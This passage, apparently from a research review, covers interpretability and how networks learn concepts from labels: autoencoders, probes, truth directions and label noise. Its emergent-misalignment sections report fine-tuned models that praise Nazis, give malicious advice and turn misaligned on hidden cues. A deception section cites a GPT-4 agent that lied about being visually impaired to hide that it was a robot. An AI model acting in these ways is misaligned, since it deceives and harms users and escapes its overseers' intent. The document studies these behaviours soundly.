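This gives 0.5 for three directions in two dimensions, but only about 0.015 for 40,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions. A large model could therefore store ten times as many features as it has dimensions with little interference, as long as few of them are active at once.

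### What sparse autoencoders recover

A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition by rebuilding each activation vector from a small number of units. In a language model, researchers usually can't check the result, because nobody knows the true features. Board games are an exception. Shi and colleagues report a 2024 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on a network trained only to predict the moves in written-out chess games. Probes could read the position of the pieces from its activations almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98, so the network had learned the board from the moves alone. The units of the best sparse autoencoders scored 0.48 on the same measure, compared with 0.11 for autoencoders trained on a network with random weights. The best autoencoders had therefore found real concepts, but far fewer than the network contained.

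An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. In a test with 3,200 invented features in 100 dimensions, two common designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but identified only three features. Another design identified 99.9% of the features. When some features were much more frequent than others, as they probably are in text, the designs identified between 7% and 43% of them.

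It is also not enough for the units to be easy to describe. In one common test, a language model gets a description of a unit and predicts when the unit will be active. Trained autoencoders score 0.90, and autoencoders with part of their weights frozen at random values score 0.87. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, warns against treating different achievements as the same. A unit may predict the sentiment of a text, or let researchers change the sentiment of the output, without being what the model uses to judge sentiment.

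Some errors follow from the autoencoder's loss. Suppose one feature means "starts with S" and another means "the word is *short*". An autoencoder with a unit for each would activate both units on the word "short", at a sparsity penalty of 2. If the unit for "short" also carries the information about the first letter, the other unit can stay inactive, which lowers the penalty to 1 without making the reconstruction worse. Researchers call this absorption and have found this case in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Someone looking at the examples that activate the "starts with S" unit would see only words that start with S, and wouldn't notice that "short" was missing.

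The opposite error is splitting, in which one concept is spread over many units. On artificial data with only two true features, a randomly built autoencoder with 1,000 units achieved a lower loss than the best one with two units. Having more units is therefore weak evidence that a model has more concepts.

Newer methods try to recover the computation as well as the features. Transcoders are networks that learn to imitate a layer's computation using units that are rarely active. In an 18-layer language model, a transcoder spanning all the layers accounted for 61% of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, compared with 37% for separate transcoders in each layer. For the transcoder spanning all the layers, the other 39% passed through parts of the activations it failed to reconstruct. Researchers who applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku judged that it gave a satisfying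 explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Concepts a model can put into words

The tokens are the only parts of a language model that come with names. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used them to name directions in the hidden layers. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activations affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts:

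J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Multiplying a layer's activations by J and then applying the model's output weights gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations tend to make the model produce eventually.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected new answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions.

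Only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at a time, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, but they have a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then split the model's representation of each concept into a part made up of token directions, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Replacing the token-direction part with another concept's put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

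The method partly guarantees that result, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the output. A test on 90 two-step questions is more informative, because the swapped concept was an intermediate step rather than the answer. Swapping the token-based part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder.

The lens finds only concepts that can be named with a single token, and it doesn't capture effects that aren't roughly linear. Shi and colleagues also point out that the work is self-published and depends on a company's own models, and they found no replication of it.

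### Opaque on the inside

Labelled classifiers and language models differ mainly in their outputs, and both can be hard to understand internally. People assigned the meaning "tabby" to one output of an ImageNet classifier, but they did not assign meanings to the thousands of units below it. Some of those units respond to one clear feature, such as a curve, while others are as mixed as the units in a language model. Even the "tabby" output may depend more on fur texture than on the shape of a cat.

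A language model has no output for most concepts, but people can ask it about them. Its answer can be correct without describing how the model works, as Gurnee and colleagues found with text broken into lines of equal width. Claude could continue the text and break the lines at about the right column, so it must have tracked the width. When asked for the line width in one passage, it correctly answered 46. The researchers then used the lens to replace every number in the forties with one in the sixties. The answer changed to 65, but the line breaks did not move.

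An experiment with languages had a similar result. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations, it identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model seems to use one representation of the language to write and another to talk about it. The two usually agree without this intervention, so asking a model about a concept does provide evidence, but that evidence is about the part of the model that produces the answer.

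### Does one sentence follow from another?

Supervised classifiers and language models can both judge whether one sentence follows from another. A supervised classifier, such as one trained on MultiNLI, has outputs for "follows", "contradicts" and "neither". A language model gets the two sentences with a question and produces a word such as "yes" or "no", which it has learned to use from all kinds of text. In principle, the classifier's outputs have the clearer meaning.

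According to *UNMASK*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) and McCoy and colleagues (2019) established that classifiers for this task relied partly on word cues. In MultiNLI, for example, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradicts", with an odds ratio of 2.86. If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, then about 59% of the pairs with it are. Another cue was word overlap. A second sentence that repeats the words of the first usually follows from it, but "The lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't follow from "The judge thanked the lawyer". McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS from pairs for which the overlap rule often fails.

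*UNMASK*, from August 2026, tests whether classifiers use such cues or whether the cues are merely present in the data. A language model proposes word patterns, and a statistical test keeps those that predict a label. A language model then rewrites sentence pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer. If the classifier then gives the associated label a lower probability, it was relying on the pattern. People checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that 94 kept the correct answer.

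Of the ten strongest patterns in MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither used one of the best predictors, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, which had an odds ratio of 10. The same test found no shortcuts in classifiers that predict whether a review is positive. Words like "wonderful" strongly predict that label, but they are part of what the label means, and the classifiers were still correct when a rewrite expressed the same opinion in other words.

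After ordinary training, BERT got about 52% of the HANS pairs right and RoBERTa about 74%. The best correction raised these figures to 65% and 79%. Both models were pretrained on unlabelled text and then trained on the same labelled pairs, so the researchers credit RoBERTa's stronger pretraining for its lower dependence on word overlap. RoBERTa had no such advantage when the two models classified online comments as toxic or not. Its worst-group accuracy was 56% and BERT's was 59%, because both models associated mentions of certain groups of people with toxicity. Pretraining on text can make a better feature available, but later training on labels can still lead the model to use a shortcut.

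BERT and RoBERTa are old and small by current standards. For newer chat models, *UNMASK* examined RewardBench 2, a collection of better and worse answers for testing reward models, which score answers during the training of chat models. On safety questions, an apologetic refusal predicted the label perfectly, with an odds ratio of 161. In another part, long and heavily formatted answers tended to be worse, and in mathematics a teacher-like opening predicted the better answer. These are associations in the data, since *UNMASK* didn't test whether any reward model uses them. Some may not be shortcuts, because refusing a dangerous request is often the right answer and refusals commonly begin with an apology.

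## Can labels find or change a concept inside a language model?

A language model has no dedicated output for concepts such as truth or deception, but researchers can label texts for these concepts after pretraining. They can then search the model's activations for a pattern that matches the labels, or fine-tune the model on labelled examples to change its behaviour.

### What a probe's accuracy means

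The most common tool for finding a concept is a linear probe. If h is the list of activations at one token, the probe computes

p = softmax(A·h + b)

Training adjusts only the weights A and the constants b, while the language model stays fixed. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe needs only one direction w in the space of activations:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns a score z into a probability.

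Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed an early language model, ELMo, for parts of speech. A linear probe predicted the right tag out of 45 for 97.2% of words. But a probe can also memorize tags from its labels. "Cow" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that can identify the word can learn to tag it correctly, even if the model represents nothing about nouns.

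To measure this, Hewitt and Liang built a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "cow" might always have tag 17. A probe can only learn such tags by memorizing them word by word. Its selectivity is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
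| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on the real tags but memorized far more of the random ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were 0.6 points less accurate but 5.4 points more selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first. Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

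*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task's random tags dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so subtracting it from accuracy on the real tags doesn't cleanly separate their contributions.

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is there. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction and let the rest of the model run:

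h′ = h + α·w

If a shift along a direction changes the output as a change in the concept would, the model probably uses something along that direction. Deleting a direction is less informative, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction can't test whether the model needs the concept. The same information may also lie along other directions, so the output could stay the same even if the model depends on that information.

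### A direction for truth

Truth is a good test case because people can label simple statements with near certainty. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta, using statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four."

The researchers first looked for where the model stores a statement's truth. The prompt ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, followed by "This statement is:". They then copied activations, one position at a time, from a run in which the city was Toronto. This pushed the answer towards "TRUE" at three places: the city's name, the end of the prompt, and the last word and full stop of the statement. The third place is interesting because the model could store a summary of the whole statement there.

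Next they needed a direction. The usual method, logistic regression, trains w with the cross-entropy loss. Marks and Tegmark instead subtracted the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

Logistic regression and the difference in means can give different directions. Suppose truth moves the activations by (1, 0) and falsehood by (−1, 0), while the topic adds some multiple of (1, 1), anywhere from −3 to 3. Logistic regression tends towards the direction (1, −1), because the effect of the topic cancels out and the classes separate perfectly. If topic is unrelated to truth, the difference in means is (2, 0), the direction in which truth moves the activations. The first direction is better for classifying statements, and the second is better for changing what the model treats as true.

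Probes transferred well between topics in the larger models. Probes trained only on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meaning of Spanish words. These two kinds of statement seem to have little in common apart from being true or false.

### The word "not"

Earlier truth probes had done worse. According to Marks and Tegmark, Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that one set of probes failed on statements containing the word "not". These probes may have learned a shortcut. Just as a network can learn to detect grass instead of cows, a probe trained only on statements without "not" can learn to detect whether two names are associated instead of whether the statement is true. "Paris" and "France" are just as closely associated in "Paris is not in France" as in "Paris is in France", but only the second statement is true.

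Text probability is a similar shortcut. The probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model gave to statements about cities correlated with their truth at 0.85 for plain statements and −0.63 for negated ones.

The remedy is again to add examples that stop association from predicting the label, as with cows on sand. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements together with their negations, the probes did better on other negated statements. The results also depend on the model. In the 13-billion-parameter version, true and false statements about larger numbers separated in the opposite direction from those about smaller numbers. In the 70-billion-parameter version, both separated in the same direction, so the larger model seems to have a more general representation of truth.

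To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers shifted the activations of false statements towards "true" and the reverse. Let D be the probability of answering "TRUE" minus that of answering "FALSE". The effect of the shift on false statements is

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

Suppose D averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.5. The effect is then 1.1/1.4, or 0.79. An effect of 1 means that, after the shift, the model treats false statements just as it treats true ones. The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter model on statements about Spanish words.

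| Probe's training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

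Both methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their effects on the model's answers differed by a factor of two to six in the first four rows. So a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its direction affects the model's answers.

The direction in the last row came from text that states no facts, labelled only by how probable its last word was. It still changed many answers, so an intervention that changes answers may not show that a direction represents truth. Probability and truth are closely correlated for the Spanish statements, which may be the reason, but Marks and Tegmark list the result among those they can't explain. They also used only uncontroversial statements, so their direction might represent "commonly believed" instead of "true". Separating the two would require labelled examples of popular errors and of truths that few people accept.

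*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of how such a direction could arise without labels. The researchers trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. A model can predict the next statement in such text better if it represents whether the earlier statements are true. Their model memorized individual facts within a few steps, and only much later developed a direction that separated true statements from false ones. The researchers found a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

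### Why deception is harder to label

An annotator can label "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false by checking an atlas, but labeling it as a lie requires knowing which city the model represents as the capital. If the model represents Canberra as the capital, the sentence may be deceptive, but if it represents Sydney as the capital, the sentence is a mistake. The label therefore depends on information that the probe is partly meant to uncover.

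To be lying, the model also has to be trying to mislead someone. Marks and Tegmark point out that a model that is asked to answer incorrectly and says Paris is in Egypt is following instructions. A probe trained on such examples might detect the instruction and miss a lie that nobody requested.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which they need to train a deception probe reliably and measure how well it works. Sometimes a model's written reasoning provides evidence for a label. In a case OpenAI documented in 2023, a GPT-4 agent wrote that it should hide being a robot, then told a person that it was visually impaired. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds for the shortage of examples and find them useful but probably insufficient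 on their own.

### Probes and autoencoders on the same task

Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, but someone still has to work out what each feature stands for. When good labels exist, probes tend to detect concepts better, as in the chess experiment described earlier. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared the two approaches on text classification tasks. Autoencoder features did better on some tasks but had no consistent advantage.

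This is likely because a probe can combine all the activations in whatever way fits the labels. An autoencoder is trained without the labels, so it may split the concept or lose part of it. Autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows which concept to label, as was the case after a surprising result in early 2025.

### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't warn the user about it. In this kind of training, the tokens of the answer serve as the labels. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that when the researchers asked the model about other things, it expressed hostility to humans, gave malicious advice and admired Nazis. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves against the intentions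 of the people who build or use it.

According to Owain Evans, one of the researchers, the model gave such answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The Decoder also describes two control models, neither of which showed misalignment. One was trained on the same requests with secure code, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to cause the misalignment. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its training data had asked for it for educational purposes, so the effect depends on the context of the request as well as the code.

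Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect without code by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Correct advice didn't produce the effect. One model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts on other subjects.

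### A narrow habit or a broad character

Under the most common interpretation, the training examples fit both a narrow habit, "put security flaws in code", and a broad character, "harm the user". Both make the training answers more likely, and because every example is about code, the examples don't show whether the behaviour should extend beyond code. The same ambiguity arises when every cow in a set of training photos stands on grass.

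A network could favour the broad rule if it is simpler or easier to reach. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* cites a study in which the generally misaligned solution consistently reached a lower loss than the narrow one. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a mathematical reason why simplicity can win even at some cost in accuracy. In Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible settings of a network by how well they explain the data, the preferred kind of solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

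n·ℓ + λ·log n

where n is the number of examples, ℓ is the average loss, and λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose the narrow rule has a loss that is lower by 0.01 but a λ that is higher by 10. With 1,000 examples, its better fit is worth 10 and its complexity costs 69, so the broad rule wins. The narrow rule wins only with more than about 9,100 examples. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, so this is an analogy and not a prediction about GPT-4o.

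Wang and colleagues looked for the broad character inside the model. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million units on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They compared each unit's activity on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, before and after fine-tuning. They then tested each of the 1,000 units whose activity had increased most by adding its direction to the original model's activations.

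The unit with the strongest effect, named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Its increase in activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the study. Several of the next strongest units responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

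The feature also became more active before the model's behaviour changed. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already clearly more active when 5% was bad.

### Evidence against a single evil character

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to the evil-character explanation because a model with an evil character should behave badly on every subject. They fine-tuned six open models on insecure code or bad advice and tested them on 822 prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the average activations of the training prompts. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to this average. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, compared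 with −0.07 for the original models.

This correlation is for groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest, so distance predicts the answer to a single prompt less well. Adding random tokens to a question could also change the answers considerably, but distance did not predict these changes.

A more direct comparison is between fine-tuned models and models instructed to be evil. On the same prompts, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.75 for the fine-tuned models but only −0.08 for the instructed ones, so fine-tuning doesn't have the same effect as telling a model to be evil.

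The format of the training examples also matters. Reformatting three training sets without changing their content, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. In one model, Olmo, the internal direction for misalignment after medical training was similar to the one after financial training (a cosine of 0.77) but unrelated to the one after insecure-code training (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised them to 15.3%.

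These results rule out the idea that every training set fully activates the same character. A weaker version is still possible, in which fine-tuning strengthens several existing characters to different degrees, mostly in situations like the training examples. Wang and colleagues' own data fit this version, since different training sets activated different mixtures of features in GPT-4o, with insecure code producing the most unusual mixture.

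A rival explanation is that fine-tuning removes safety training rather than creating malice. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes that the model reverts to predicting all the kinds of text it learned from. The title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) likewise refers to fine-tuning that "erodes" safety alignment. But the loss of safety training can't explain a result from Wang and colleagues, who also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. That model scored 7% for misalignment beforehand, because of a few narrow problems, and became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice.

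Some of the reported effects may also come from details of the data. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 120 examples of secure code were enough to return the misaligned model almost to normal. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reported rapid recovery at first, but found that differences in answer length largely explained it. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

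### Changing how the examples are framed

If a model learns a broad character because nothing else explains the training answers, giving it another explanation should make this less likely. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removed it for the test. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment after training on insecure code and on two other data sets. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

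The method seems to work by shrinking the error signal. Suppose a model gives the next token in an insecure line of code a probability of 2% under normal instructions and 50% when told to be malicious. The error signal pushing up that token's score is 0.98 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. Because the instruction already makes the token more likely, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction.

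Several experiments support this account. An instruction that resembled a successful one but didn't mention flawed code had no protective effect. In another test, the researchers trained a model to answer in Spanish whenever the instruction was "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capital letters, with "You are Bob" added to each example. The model learned to use capitals but mostly didn't learn to use Spanish by default. The same procedure worked less well with "Alice", whom the model had learned to associate with capitals. The account would also explain the educational control, in which the user's request already gives a reason for the insecure code.

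One of Tan and colleagues' data sets contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These are not obviously malicious, but the data set still caused some misalignment. The instruction to be malicious reduced this misalignment too. The researchers suggest that the model treats such answers as a sign of bad intent, but they have no direct evidence for this.

An instruction can absorb a behaviour only if it brings that behaviour out. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such instructions often fail to bring out the bad behaviour, perhaps because the model refuses. It also cites earlier work in which instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly gave better protection. Asking for "a villainous and wicked advisor" produced more misalignment than the original wording.

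The protection is incomplete, and ordinary tests can miss this. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment by giving the treated models certain instructions about code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same for three remedies: framing the examples, mixing in harmless data, and fine-tuning on good examples afterwards. The models could pass standard tests but gave broadly misaligned answers when the prompt contained a cue connected with the bad training data. The remedies had partly made the misalignment depend on context instead of removing it. For the framing method, the cues that triggered it were hard to predict.

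### New concepts or new connections?

Most of the evidence suggests that short fine-tuning mainly links new outputs to concepts the model already has. The toxic persona feature responds to characters in ordinary pretraining text, and adding it to the original GPT-4o was enough to produce misaligned answers. Misalignment can also appear without changing the weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that harmful examples in the prompt can cause broad misalignment. In Li and colleagues' tests, telling the model to be evil produced an average harm score of 50 out of 100, compared with 28 after fine-tuning on insecure code.

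Another clue comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader gives each one a single score. Wang and colleagues also caused broad misalignment this way. The score for a bad answer about car maintenance carries too little information to describe a malicious character, but it could strengthen one that the model had already learned from text.

The experiment with Bob is a small example of the same process. The model could already write Spanish and recognize the name, and fine-tuning linked the two. Retraining only the last layer of an image classifier also reuses existing features.

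These experiments don't rule out that fine-tuning can create new concepts. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on activations from pretraining text, so it could describe the fine-tuned model only in terms of features found in those activations. If fine-tuning had created a new feature, the autoencoder would have missed it or represented it as a mix of old ones. Most of the experiments also used only a few thousand examples on a narrow subject. Wang and colleagues expect that longer training may require other tools, such as crosscoders. A crosscoder learns one set of features for two models, so it could identify a feature that exists only in the fine-tuned model.

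## What does a network learn when the labels are wrong?

Most of the failures described so far, including the one with cows on grass, happened with correct labels. Annotators also make mistakes, and how much harm these mistakes do depends largely on whether they follow a pattern.

Take a training set of 1,000 cows and 1,000 camels, in which 400 of the camels are young. One team of annotators gets a fifth of the labels wrong at random. Another team labels every young camel "cow" and makes no other mistakes. Each team makes 400 mistakes, but the share of photographs labelled "cow" differs:

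| Animals | Number | Random mistakes | Young camels mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | 1,000 | 80% | 100% |
| Adult camels | 600 | 20% | 0% |
| Young camels | 400 | 20% | 100% |

The cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match these shares. With random mistakes, the best model gives "cow" a probability of 80% for every cow and 20% for every camel, so its top answer is always right. With systematic mistakes, the best model gives "cow" a probability of 100% for every young camel, so its top answer is wrong for a fifth of the animals.

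An ordinary test would rank the worse of these two models higher. If each team also labels its own test set, the model that is always right scores 80%, because a fifth of its test labels are wrong. The model that mistakes young camels for cows scores 100%, because its test labels contain the same mistake.

Random mistakes weaken the training signal without reversing it. If a model gives a cow photograph a probability p for "cow", a correct label pushes the cow score up by 1 − p and a wrong one pushes it down by p. With 20% wrong labels, the average push is

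0.8 · (1 − p) − 0.2 · p = 0.8 − p

so the score keeps rising until p reaches 80%.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks, given unlimited data, still reach the best possible accuracy when some labels are wrong. With K classes, this holds if the probability of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. The proof assumes that every wrong class is equally likely, whatever the picture shows.

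### Memorizing noise and learning from it

Networks can also fit labels that contain no information. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard image networks on them. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network, fitted all the random training labels but got only 9.78% of the test pictures right, about the same as guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, it also fitted all the training pictures, but got 85.75% of the test pictures right.

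A larger network learned 95.2% of more than a million random ImageNet labels. Networks could even fit random labels on pictures of pure noise. A network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can provably fit any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. For 50,000 pictures of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 weights, far fewer than the 1.6 million in the small Inception network.

So a lack of capacity to memorize doesn't explain why a network learns "cat" from correct labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, concludes that explanations based only on a network's architecture are usually too weak, and that they must also account for the structure of the data and the bias of the training algorithm.

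In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) found that networks can learn to recognise classes even when most of their training labels are random. They kept a set of correctly labelled pictures and added many more with random labels. On handwritten digits, a network got 91% of the test right with 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed above 85% with ten random labels for every correct one. On ImageNet, with five random labels for every correct one, the top five guesses included the right class for over 70% of pictures.

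When 100 random labels are added for every correct one, about ten of the random labels are right by chance, since there are ten digits. The correct digit gets about 11 of the 101 labels, and each wrong digit gets about ten. This small lead is enough for the network to learn the correct digit, because the effects of the wrong labels roughly cancel out while those of the correct labels add up. The network still did well when one wrong digit was more common than the others, until that digit was almost as common as the right one.

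In Zhang and colleagues' random data, no label has such a lead, so a network can lower the loss only by memorizing. When they randomized only some of the labels, the networks still memorized all of them, and test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. This test is harsher than Rolnick and colleagues' because each random label replaced a correct one. Rolnick and colleagues kept the number of correct labels fixed as they added random ones, and found that a network needs more correct labels as the noise grows. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty.

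Rolnick and colleagues mostly reused the same pictures with different labels, which could have prevented memorization, because no network can fit contradictory labels for one picture. But when they checked this on the digits by pairing each random label with a new picture, the results were practically the same.

What a network learns from wrong labels also depends on how long it trains. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual ones. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) describes these two phases when some of the labels are wrong. Early on, the correct labels dominate the gradient, and the network correctly classifies even many of the mislabeled training pictures. Later it memorizes the wrong labels and loses some of that accuracy. If training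 stops between the two phases, the network can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training on random labels sometimes helps a network learn a real task afterwards. It can also hurt, because the later layers become too specialized. Any benefit must come from the pictures, since the labels carry no information about them.

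### Mistakes with a pattern

People tend to mislabel pictures that are hard to recognize. In Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a wrong label could depend on the true class but not on the individual picture. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared human mistakes on CIFAR pictures with the same number of artificial mistakes. Networks memorized the human mistakes more easily and had more trouble learning from labels that contained them.

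Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for mistakes in ten widely used test sets. They flagged examples whose labels a trained model gave a low probability. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged example, except in the largest sets, where they checked only a sample. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong.

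| Test set | Contents | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |

These are low estimates, because the model doesn't flag every mistake. When experts checked ImageNet pictures that the model had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which raises the ImageNet estimate to about 20%. More than half of these extra cases were pictures that also showed a second class. Without them, the figure is roughly 10%.

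Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 networks on the ImageNet pictures for which the workers had agreed on a better label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Larger networks therefore seem to learn more of the annotators' mistakes. But a ResNet-50 had flagged these pictures, and a correction only counted if the workers confirmed the label it predicted, which favours ResNet-50 and probably similar networks such as ResNet-18. Over the whole test set, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking.

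ImageNet's labels have a pattern because of how its makers collected the pictures. They searched the internet for a class name and asked people whether each result showed that class. A photograph of a desk with a computer, a monitor and a keyboard could have any of the three as its label, depending on which search returned it.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, tested whether networks had learned these habits. Several networks proposed labels for each picture in the validation set, and people judged up to eight proposals at a time, so one picture could keep several labels. The researchers calculated how often someone picking at random from a picture's right labels would match its original label. If a picture has three right labels, that happens a third of the time. For pictures originally labelled "desktop computer", the figure was 29.9%.

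Two of the best networks at the time matched the original label for 71.1% of these pictures. They had learned to distinguish photographs of desks found by searching for desktop computers from those found by searching for monitors. Perhaps the computer tends to be in the middle of the picture, or the photographs come from different kinds of website. Whatever the clue is, it comes from the labelling procedure rather than the concept of a desktop computer.

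The same networks had also corrected some of the labellers' mistakes. When a recent network's answer differed from the original label and the new labels supported only one of the two, they usually supported the network's answer. This fits the two kinds of error in the camel example. Isolated mistakes have little effect because similar pictures with correct labels outnumber them, but the network does learn the errors that labellers make regularly.

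Six years later, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures again, this time with trained annotators. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of pictures that show none of the 1,000 classes. A third of the pictures had more than one right label.

Their results also separate networks trained on ImageNet's labels from models that learned mostly from other data. On pictures with one right label, the supervised network EVA-02 and the multimodal language model GPT-5.4 scored as follows against the new labels:

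| | Original label was right | Original label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 96.9% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.9% | 46.1% |

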